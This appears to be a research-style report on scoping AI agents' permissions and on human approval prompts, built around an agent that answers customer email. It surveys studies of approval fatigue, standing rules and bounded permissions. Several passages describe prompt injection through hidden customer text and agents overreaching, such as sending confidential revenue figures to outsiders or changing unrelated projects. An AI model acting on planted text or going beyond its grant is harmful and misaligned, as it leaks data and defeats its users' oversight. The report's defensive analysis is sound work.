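The company can have ordinary code compare any price in the draft with the current list. That would catch this mistake, but someone has to anticipate each kind of error. Checks like this are unlikely to catch a reply that promises a delivery date the factory can't meet or answers the wrong question.

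Attackers can use the same gap. In the FIDES example, the quarantined model reads the customer's hidden text and writes the draft. The text can't make the model fetch a contract, but it could lead the model to offer a discount. The company could require the body of the email to be trusted as well, but then the reply couldn't draw on anything in the enquiry.

Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's calls. If the agent visits a credit agency's website only when a customer has missed a payment, the agency can infer the missed payment from the visit, even if the request contains no private data. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues explain that a rule strict enough to do so would in effect forbid outside calls after the agent reads any private data.

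Labels also work only within the system that tracks them. If the agent copies part of a contract into the customer's record and the database doesn't store labels, the next agent to open the record will treat the text as an ordinary note. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called GAAP that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. This could help with other agents but not with people, since a colleague who is allowed to see the lowest price can still mention it to the customer on the phone.

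## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

If the account manager reads the reply before it goes out, she may catch errors that passed every automatic check, such as a wrong price, a delivery date the factory can't meet or a discount that the customer's hidden text introduced. But she will stop reading carefully if the agent asks for her approval too often, so her company has to decide which actions go ahead without her, which wait for her approval, and which the agent may never take.

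### Sorting actions into allow, ask and never

Four questions are enough to decide whether most actions need a person's approval. Does the task call for the action? Can someone undo it completely, and soon enough? Does it affect anyone outside the company? How sensitive is the data or account involved?

If no customer enquiry ever calls for an action, the designer should set it to "never", because "ask" gives an attacker a chance to get careless approval. If the task does call for the action, the setting can be "allow" as long as someone can easily undo the action, it stays inside the company and it exposes nothing sensitive. Otherwise the setting should usually be "ask".

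In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people that software practitioners use similar criteria. Participants weighed an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access, use of sensitive data and anything outside the task.

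For an agent that answers customer enquiries, the settings could be:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Effect outside the company | Sensitivity | Needed for the task? | Setting and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message and thread | Nothing to undo | None | Low | Yes | **Allow.** The customer has already seen it |
| Read this customer's record | Nothing to undo | None | Medium | Yes | **Allow.** The agent needs it, and she checks the reply before it leaves |
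| Draft the reply | Yes | None | Medium | Yes | **Allow.** She can change or discard it |
| Add a note to this customer's record | Yes | None | Low | Yes | **Allow.** A colleague can correct it |
| Send the reply with the brochure | No | Yes | Medium | Yes | **Ask.** She can catch errors in the text that code can't |
| Send the customer a different document | No | Yes | Varies | Sometimes | **Ask.** The customer may need it, but it could be confidential |
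| Change the email address on the record | Only partly | Later mail goes elsewhere | High | Rarely | **Ask.** A false address could redirect invoices |
| Open a password-reset email | No | Possible loss of an account | High | No | **Never.** No enquiry requires it |
| Permanently delete a message | No | None | Medium | No | **Never.** The agent can leave the message where it is |
| Set up automatic mail forwarding | Only for future mail | Yes | High | No | **Never.** It would keep leaking mail after the task ended |

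Changing an email address can have irreversible effects, even though anyone can type the old one back in. The company can't recall an invoice that went to the wrong address in the meantime. The designer should therefore consider what could happen before anyone notices a mistake.

The "never" settings apply only to the agent, so the account manager can still delete a message herself. The "ask" settings should work alongside fixed rules. For example, code can limit the reply to the customer's address, so she can concentrate on the text and can't accidentally approve a message to a stranger.

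### Yan's experiment

In August 2026, Yan tested how people use these three settings. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the participant's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

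Participants first judged eight short examples, two for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They then supervised the day in one of three ways:

- In the per-action group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the reviewer group, 44 people had help from a language model, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to them.
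- In the standing-rules group, 35 people set one rule for each category before the day began. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Model reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

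People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 97 of 245 actions. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also saved little time compared with per-action approval. The adjusted difference was 12.9 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Participants in all three groups completed most of the required actions and reported feeling in control.

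Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they left most decisions until an action came up. The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when asked. For the standing-rules group, it includes only participants whose rule for the action's category was "ask".

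| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
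| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, though Yan counts the call as overreach because the assigned task didn't include it. Even when this call is excluded, people with standing rules approved 61% of the remaining requests, compared with 32% in the per-action group.

The experiment can't show why they approved more. People who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That could raise the approval rates in the last column, but it can't explain the overall result, which counts all seven actions for every participant. Perhaps people who had asked to be consulted took each prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Some changed their minds, since participants with "ask" rules approved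 24 of the 56 requests they saw for actions that matched an example they had earlier marked "never".

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the per-action group had the most prompts and blocked the most overreach. But a day of 18 prompts, completed in a few minutes, can't show how people behave after months of using an agent.

### What Yan's result does and doesn't cover

The participants had no money or private messages at stake, and a single author designed, ran and analysed the study. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, to bring its size closer to the others. The result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned, where standing rules blocked 25.0 points less than per-action approval, but only 16 of them had written rules.

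After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable, not the 14.5-point difference from the reviewer group. The comparison with the reviewer group is also weak evidence about model reviewers, because Yan's reviewer never blocked anything. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who made the final decision.

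Each participant had one rule for all spending and another for all sending and publishing, so the experiment doesn't test finer rules, such as letting the assistant write only to a named colleague. Many people may have chosen "ask" because neither of the other answers fitted the whole category. But coarse categories don't fully explain the choice, because 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" even for private data, where "never" would have blocked only overreach. Another possible reason is that they had to write the rule without knowing what would come up that day.

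The simulated assistant also had no task-specific grant. If someone had first worked out which permissions the day's goals required, the assistant would have had no access to bank transactions, and nobody would have needed to decide whether to allow it. Yan's result therefore shows the risk of relying on "ask" as if it were a cautious middle setting, since its protection depends on how well the user answers the prompts.

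### How often people say yes

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. The paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, so by then asking for approval was little safer than allowing every command automatically.

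Many users have also turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad, and some allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. Anthropic published these figures to support its switch to automatic review, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, but the figures do record what users did.

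Research on damage to users' files suggests the same causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of this damage and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that script to run. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often careful users prevented damage.

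Over time, people also become less careful with decisions that take longer than clicking a button. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed developers who reviewed code changes written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve. The study's analysis of their comments suggests that this shift came more from habit than from justified confidence in the agents' work.

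Long before AI agents, phone makers had to decide when apps should ask for a person's approval. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions during installation, and people had to accept the whole list or give up the app. Few people read the lists and fewer understood them, according to *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015). The paper recommends asking users only when an app's access is likely to defy their expectations.

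Later versions of Android asked users for permission the first time an app requested a type of data, then reused the answer. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) found that this went against users' wishes about one time in seven, because their decisions depended on more than the app and the permission. Phones make so many requests that this error rate produced thousands of privacy violations per user each day. Participants refused 60% of requests on average, while Claude Code users refuse 3%. The two kinds of request are very different, but the figures suggest that people will say no when they understand what an app is requesting and have a reason to object.

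*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests making approval deliberately harder, flagging low-quality approvals and moving people between tasks so that they don't tire. Rotation could work for a team that shares a queue of code reviews. It would suit the account manager less well, since a colleague who doesn't know the customer may not notice a wrong promise. Her company would do better to send her fewer requests. If she handles 20 enquiries a day and each takes six calls, asking about every call would produce 120 prompts a day. Under the settings in the table, an ordinary enquiry produces one prompt instead of six.

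### When to interrupt a task

A single check is more useful if it comes at the right time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how people correct agents that make mistakes in multi-step tasks. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. Most participants checked whether the final result was right, looked back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was tedious.

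Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i*, and her next check comes after step *j*. The expected time she will need to finish the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + *P*(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*(first error at *m*) · [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time needed to finish from step *j*. The sum covers each step *m*, from *i* + 1 to *j*, where the first error could occur. A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the checks that give the lowest total. More frequent checks add confirmation time but leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error. Even a fairly reliable agent may need a check during a task. If each of the account manager's six calls has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 74%.

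The researchers then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule reduced average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

The study compared this schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule is better than asking at every step or before risky steps. The agents made ordinary mistakes and were not under attack. The older models that Zhou and colleagues cite often completed only 30–60% of benchmark tasks, and a more accurate agent would need fewer checks.

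The model also minimises the user's time without accounting for harm. It assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, which works for a shopping cart but not for an email already sent to a customer. A company could use such a schedule for ordinary errors, but it should always put a check before an action that nobody can undo. For the account manager, the best time to check is just before the reply goes out. By then the agent has found the brochure and drafted the text, so she can check the result of several calls at once. She still can't tell from the draft whether the agent has written in the wrong customer's record.

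### Comparing designs in Janus

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing different ways of involving users in permission decisions. The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a language model could reduce users' mental effort. No design was best in every situation.

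A company can't remove the user from approval decisions altogether. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the user may know whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. But relying on her knowledge works less well if she approves requests without reading them, so Brigham and colleagues argue that designers have to account for fatigue.

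Yan also describes Janus simulations in which an assistant turns one decision into a broader rule. A rule that suited the original case didn't always fit a later one. Simulated users make it practical to compare many designs under the same conditions, but they can't show how often a real account manager would approve something she shouldn't.

### What an approval request should show

Many current approval prompts give the user little information for deciding whether to allow an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only "Allow this action?" Coding agents often do better with file edits by showing the exact changes.

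*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain description of the action, a sign of whether someone can undo it, and a way to edit it as well as approve or reject it. The request should also explain what happens if the user doesn't answer, and the agent should then wait. For the account manager, a request could look like this:

| Part of the request | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Her task | Answer the enquiry, attach the brochure and log the reply |
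| Action | Send an email from your address |
| Recipient | buyer@customer.example, outside the company, matches the customer's record |
| Attachment | `brochure.pdf`, with a preview |
| Message | The full text of the reply |
| Undo | Not possible after sending |
| Choices | Send, edit, or don't send |
| No answer | The draft stays unsent |

The program should build this approval request from the actual call and from records that outsiders can't change. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests letting the user see the agent's reasons, but a compromised agent can give a convincing reason for a harmful action. The account manager can judge the action better by comparing it with what she asked the agent to do.

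A refusal should also make clear what the user objects to. If she rejects an email because it has a contract attached, the agent might paste the contract's text into the body and ask again. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or an entire approach. She could then choose "don't send this file" or "don't share any contract information". The program has to enforce the wider refusal through the agent's permission grant, since the agent could ignore a written instruction.

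### Limiting what a yes covers

An approval should cover only the action on the screen. One way to enforce this is as follows:

1. The program freezes the call, including the recipient, the text and the contents of every attachment, and computes a digital fingerprint of it.
2. It builds the approval request from that frozen call.
3. If the account manager says yes, it stores the fingerprint with an expiry time.
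4. Just before sending, it computes the fingerprint again and sends the email only if the two match.
5. It then marks the approval as used.

If the agent swaps the brochure for another file after she agrees, the fingerprints differ and the program must get her approval again. If she edits the message herself, her approval covers the edited version.

An unrelated system also called *Janus* (2026) ties approvals to exact proposals in this way. Its tests of loan payments also show why the description has to be accurate. A fixed limit stopped every loan whose declared amount was too high, even when a simulated approver approved everything. But the system paid several loans for which a model had declared less than the amount requested.

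An "always allow" permission covers far more than one specific action. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user who lets an agent use a GitHub tool to review one public issue may also give it access to every repository the tool can reach. Narrower rules, such as those ConLeash offers, reduce this risk.

Yan suggests that software could learn such rules from experience. If a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could offer to stop asking about that recipient but keep asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The software would then turn a tired user's twenty quick approvals into a permanent rule. The company can reduce this risk by offering the rule later, outside the task, with a list of the messages it would have allowed. The account manager would then consider the rule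 carefully instead of approving it as one more request in a series.

### Drafts, delays and undo

Some actions don't need a prompt because the work itself can include a review. If the agent may only draft emails, the account manager can read and correct the reply in her usual mail program, then send it herself. She could still send it without reading it, but the agent can't send it for her. This is probably the best arrangement for most customer replies, although her company would need the gateway described earlier if it uses Gmail.

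The agent can also present a whole plan for approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Users seem to read the plans, though they may reject many because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger. Once a plan is approved, the agent should take only the steps in it, and any additional step should need a new decision.

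For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. Yan didn't test either idea. With a countdown, silence counts as consent, so it works only if the user is likely to be watching. It could suit a calendar entry that the agent adds while the account manager is at her desk, but not a change it makes at night.

Undo allows more time to correct a mistake, if the company keeps the old version and somebody notices the error. The customer database can store each earlier value of a record, and the mail service can keep deleted messages in the bin. A daily list of the agent's changes would give the account manager a chance to find errors before the bin empties. Confidential information sent to a customer can't be recovered this way, because deleting the sent message doesn't remove the customer's copy.

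## Whether narrow permissions make people trust agents

A company that narrows its agent's permissions usually wants to reduce accidents and to get its employees to use the agent. The account manager won't hand over her customers' enquiries if she worries about what the agent might send. Narrow permissions could reassure her, but they could also make her overconfident, or annoy her until she stops using the agent.

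### Stated trust, granted access and warranted trust

Stated trust is how much people say they trust an agent when a researcher asks them, often on a scale from 1 to 5. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because someone who gives an agent a 4 may be thinking of how well it writes rather than what it could do with their mailbox.

Researchers can observe whether people grant an agent access, or ask whether they would, but people can grant access without trusting the agent. When Li and colleagues screened 16 people for a user study of ConLeash, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

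Trust is warranted when it matches the protection a person has. To measure that, a researcher has to compare what the person believes the agent can do with what it can actually do. If the account manager believes her agent can't send a contract to a customer, but a test shows that it can, her trust is misplaced, however highly she rates the agent. Her trust can also be too low, for example if she keeps checking recipients that fixed code has already checked.

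A narrow permission is a reason to trust only that the agent will stay within it. If the account manager reads a reply less carefully because she knows a rule has limited the recipient, she could even miss more wrong prices than she would without the rule.

### Granting more when the permission is bounded

ConLeash's user study provides the most direct evidence that people grant access more readily when that access is limited. Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with the usual tool-level prompt. Each participant did three tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order of the interfaces and the tasks assigned to each. The agent's actions were prerecorded, so every participant faced the same calls. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond what was asked. In one of these, it emailed a project update to a client as requested, then sent confidential revenue figures to two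 people at other companies.

Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the tool-level prompt. Of the 16 participants, 15 gave it more often with ConLeash. All the lasting permissions given through ConLeash were limited in some way, such as to one folder, and together they let 41.9% of the agent's calls run without a prompt.

Participants also rated both interfaces from 1 to 5. The table shows the median ratings.

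| Statement | Tool-level prompt | ConLeash |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 4 | 5 |
| The prompts did not disrupt my task too much | 3 | 4 |
| I could decide quickly | 3 | 4 |
| I felt comfortable that later actions stayed within what I intended | 3 | 5 |

Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. That is a strong result for such a small group, but a researcher moderated each session by video call, so participants may have favored the new system out of politeness.

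The 3.5 ratio is harder to interpret. The tool-level prompt had one lasting option, while ConLeash offered lasting permissions of different widths, so someone clicking carelessly was more likely to grant a lasting permission with ConLeash. The 13.3% also looks low for a group in which most people admitted using "Always Allow" to clear prompts. Perhaps they took more care because a researcher was watching. If they choose "Always Allow" more often when unobserved, ConLeash would increase lasting permissions by less than the study suggests.

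The study doesn't establish whether participants' extra comfort was warranted, because Li and colleagues don't report how often participants stopped the agent when it went too far. Some of it probably was, since ConLeash caught most of the boundary crossings in developers' real sessions. But the statement about comfort refers to what the user intended, and ConLeash can only check the agent's actions against the boundary the user approved.

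All 16 participants also said they would trust ConLeash over a model reviewer, although none of them used one in the study. The researchers described a conflict in which Claude Code's auto mode would approve an action as safe and ConLeash would ask the user. One participant chose ConLeash because it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". That reason favors any system that asks, including the tool-level prompt that participants liked less. It also depends on people answering well. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused far fewer of the dangerous ones than its model reviewer blocked.

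### What practitioners say makes them grant access

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions selected the circumstances that made them more likely to grant a request.

| More likely to grant access when | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| The access is read-only | 98.1% |
| The agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
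| The scope of access is clearly bounded | 81.3% |
| They trust the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

More people chose clear bounds than chose safeguards or a trusted vendor, possibly because a user can picture "only this folder", while "safeguards" is vague. The difference may also come from how the options were worded, and choosing an item from a list doesn't show how much it would change anyone's decision.

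In the survey, 56.1% also wanted finer controls over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. This makes sense if the respondent is worried about harm outside those folders, but it won't prevent mistakes inside them. One of the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too.

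In the interviews, some people said they trusted agents because of controlled environments or safeguards their employers provided. Others trusted agents from experience, which is a weaker basis because ordinary work doesn't show how an agent responds to a planted instruction. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

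### Trust in the same agent varies by task

A single rating of an agent can hide large differences between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail. The students used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered seven questions on a scale of 1 to 5, one each on success, trust, supervision, usefulness, transparency, wish for approval and need to verify the result. The table shows the average ratings for three of these.

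| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The wish for approval was significantly higher for the email than for any of the other four tasks. Trust was significantly lower for the email than for every other task except the schedule.

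OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students raised this as a concern, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction delegation regret, which is regret over an action the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. Sending was part of the assigned task, so the agent had not overreached. One student had explicitly told it to send the email once written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Users who ask an agent to send something may therefore still expect to review it first.

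The students had milder regrets about smaller actions. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. One complained that it had "failed to mention" the extra file. A notice afterwards would probably have been enough for an action this easy to undo.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. They cite the submission check, which could have affected a grade but caused no drop in trust. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't separate the effects of these differences.

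The low trust in the email task could have other explanations. Students also rated this task the least successful, so they may have trusted the agent less because the email was worse. Everyone did the email task second, so the order of the tasks may also have affected the ratings. No student used a version of OpenClaw with narrower permissions or a preview, so the study can show where students wanted more control but not whether having it would have raised their trust. On average, they rated their willingness to use the agent in future "with the right safeguards" at 4.45 out of 5, but this is their prediction of what they would do.

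### What people chose for work data

In a larger study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people decided which data an assistant could share. The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a future personal assistant. They first answered five questions about which tools and data a request would need, then decided what data to share in 20 more requests, from areas such as health, finance and work.

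For each type of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it. For data that work requests needed, they answered as follows:

| Tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Withhold, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Cloud drive | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |

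People were much more willing to give standing access to a calendar than to email or a drive, even though all three are ordinary office tools. A single permission for "work data" would therefore suit few people. For every tool, the most common answer was to share but have the agent ask again next time. Participants in Yan's experiment similarly set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved much of what the rules were meant to catch.

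Wu and colleagues also found that older participants chose "always share" less often, and that people who knew more about AI and used it more were more willing to share.

### How people responded to an agent's mistakes

Wu and colleagues had the assistant ask for something the task didn't need, along with the data it did, in 5 of the 20 requests. The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% for the ordinary requests and 25.6% for these five. The share who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%, so more people permanently refused something.

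Wu and colleagues interpret this as people becoming more cautious when an agent makes mistakes. That is plausible, but only a quarter of the requests contained a mistake, so participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" for those requests. This alone could explain some of the rise from 17.2% to 25.6%. The rise in "never share" is better evidence because it happened despite the smaller number of requests.

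Neither figure shows that people lost trust in the agent and then granted it less on later, unrelated tasks. Participants may have noticed the unneeded item and refused it, as a careful person should. A measure of lost trust would need to compare participants' decisions about identical, legitimate requests before and after they saw the agent make a mistake.

### Granting too much and too little

Wu and colleagues had decided in advance which data each request needed, so they could also check whether people's grants were appropriate. No participant got every decision right. At least once, 97.0% shared unnecessary data and 91.1% withheld necessary data. Participants shared too much far more often than they shared too little.

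The paper reports that 90% of participants granted too much for at least 15.4% of requests, but that 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of data types. These figures can't describe the same set of decisions, because then at most 10% of participants could have reached 90% accuracy. The paper presumably uses a different total for each, so the exact rate of over-granting is uncertain.

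People often withheld the data they considered most sensitive, even when the task needed it. They refused to share Social Security numbers in about 46% of such cases and a child's name in about 65%. Some of these refusals were sensible because, as Wu and colleagues note, a made-up name would sometimes work just as well. People were less careful with data that looked harmless. They shared the name of a workspace on the messaging service Slack in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it.

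Participants had already said which data they thought each request needed, so the researchers could compare these judgements with the permissions they gave:

| Was the data needed? | Did the participant think so? | Shared | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% | 21.5% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 62.5% |

The last row is the most worrying because participants let the assistant have data more than a third of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. A lack of warning can't explain this, since every request included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Perhaps participants assumed that the assistant must have a reason for asking.

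This weakens the case for relying on users to set narrow permissions. If the account manager's agent asked for the contracts folder as well as the brochure, she might recognise that the task didn't need the contracts and still say yes. If her company had prepared the grant for the task, she would not have the chance to approve the extra access.

### Predicting what someone would allow

If people's choices are predictable, software could make some of them automatically. Wu and colleagues tested this with a system that gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a description of each participant and a list of their earlier decisions. The system then added suggestions based on the choices of participants with similar histories, using only suggestions that were likely to be right.

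The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 87.4% of those about work. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of the decisions, so the user would still have had to make the rest.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always share" and "never share" answers, which were fewer than half of the total. This excluded the cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again, which may be the hardest to predict. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the remaining 7,563 answers, so always predicting yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any history of a participant's decisions, the system did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Adding earlier decisions from one to four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%, so most of its value comes from data about the individual participant.

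Wrongly sharing data is also worse than wrongly withholding it. In 15.2% of the cases where participants had chosen "never share", the system predicted that they would share. Accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data, such as payment details (59.1%), although most of those errors were refusals to share.

Even a perfect predictor of users' permission decisions would reproduce their habit of granting more access than a task needs. Users could find the agent trustworthy because it would rarely do anything they would have refused, yet it would still have unnecessary access. A company could use such predictions to choose among permissions that are both needed for the task and within the role ceiling, but it shouldn't use them to grant anything more.

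### When control makes people less careful

An earlier privacy paper, *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013), reported experiments in which people who felt more control over the release of their personal information became more willing to disclose sensitive details. But control over release doesn't limit what others do with the information afterwards, so having more control could leave people more exposed, a problem known as the control paradox.

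ConLeash's results allow a rough calculation of when the same thing would happen with agents. In every 100 decisions, participants gave about 46 lasting permissions with ConLeash and 13 with the tool-level prompt. The total amount of lasting access therefore falls only if

46.3 × *w* < 13.3, so *w* < 0.29

where *w* is the reach of an average bounded permission as a share of an average tool-level one. Permission to search one folder easily passes this test compared with permission to search a whole disk. Permission to email any outside address may not, since it covers nearly everything an attacker could want from the mail tool. The calculation ignores overlaps between permissions, and Li and colleagues don't report how wide participants' choices were, so it can't settle whether they ended up safer. It does show that a company should look at how much access people grant in total as well as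 how narrow each permission is.

Feeling in control also doesn't reliably mean that users are protected. Participants in Yan's study reported feeling in control, even those in the group that blocked the least overreach. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let it create a draft without asking.

Finer control can also become a burden. Pochampally and colleagues warn that if an agent has too many settings, people may ignore them and leave it too permissive or too restrictive. ConLeash's participants, however, found its longer menus quicker to deal with than the simple prompt, though their sessions lasted about an hour and the novelty may wear off. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

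A detailed permission request can also alert people to dangers they had not considered. At the end of the ConLeash study, participants read four short scenarios in which "Always Allow" let an agent do something its user had not intended. Most had not expected these outcomes, and their median concern was 5 out of 5. Similar information in a real product might put some people off using the agent. That could hurt the vendor's sales, but it would benefit anyone who had trusted the agent because they didn't know what the permission covered.

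The effect of reminders also makes Wu and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They first asked participants about privacy, to make them think as carefully as they might when training a real assistant. People in a hurry at work may grant even more permissions than these participants did.

### How well the participants represent office workers

| Study | Participants | What they were deciding about |
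|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 16 people from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, 9 of them daily users of AI agents | Recorded and live tasks with invented files and messages |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 practitioners in interviews; 107 answering survey questions on permissions | Their own use of agents, from memory |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 US adults from Prolific | Personal and work data for an imagined assistant |
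| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 computer science undergraduates at one university | Student tasks with invented documents |

Most of these studies over-represent people who are comfortable with software. The account manager may never have seen a file path in a permission request, and she might not find ConLeash's options as clear as the study's participants did. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to want at least as much confirmation as the students they studied. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that people familiar with AI share more data. But people who want more confirmation won't necessarily make better use of it.

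Only Salerno and colleagues' participants described permission decisions in their own jobs. They were volunteers from the researchers' contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong views on agents may be over-represented. Of the respondents, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. If the account manager refused that access, the agent could not start the task. Many respondents were probably thinking of coding agents, which rarely need email access, so the figure is weak evidence about people whose work consists of answering mail.

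Wu and colleagues had the broadest sample, but they asked mostly about people's own data. An employee decides about data that belongs to her company and its customers. She may take less care because someone else bears much of the loss, or more care because she could lose her job over a leak. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects, which suggests that fear for their jobs does make some people more careful.

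Records of everyday use can avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's figures on the standing rules that Claude Code users write, for instance, come from people doing their own work. But such records show only what people allowed. Someone who writes a broad rule may trust the agent, or may just be tired of permission prompts.

### Testing scope on its own

None of these four studies isolates the effect of narrow permissions on trust. ConLeash changed how broad a permission was, but it also gave people more options and more information about each call. Wu and colleagues varied the data and offered the same four answers throughout. Pochampally and colleagues varied the task but kept the same agent. Salerno and colleagues asked people about their habits.

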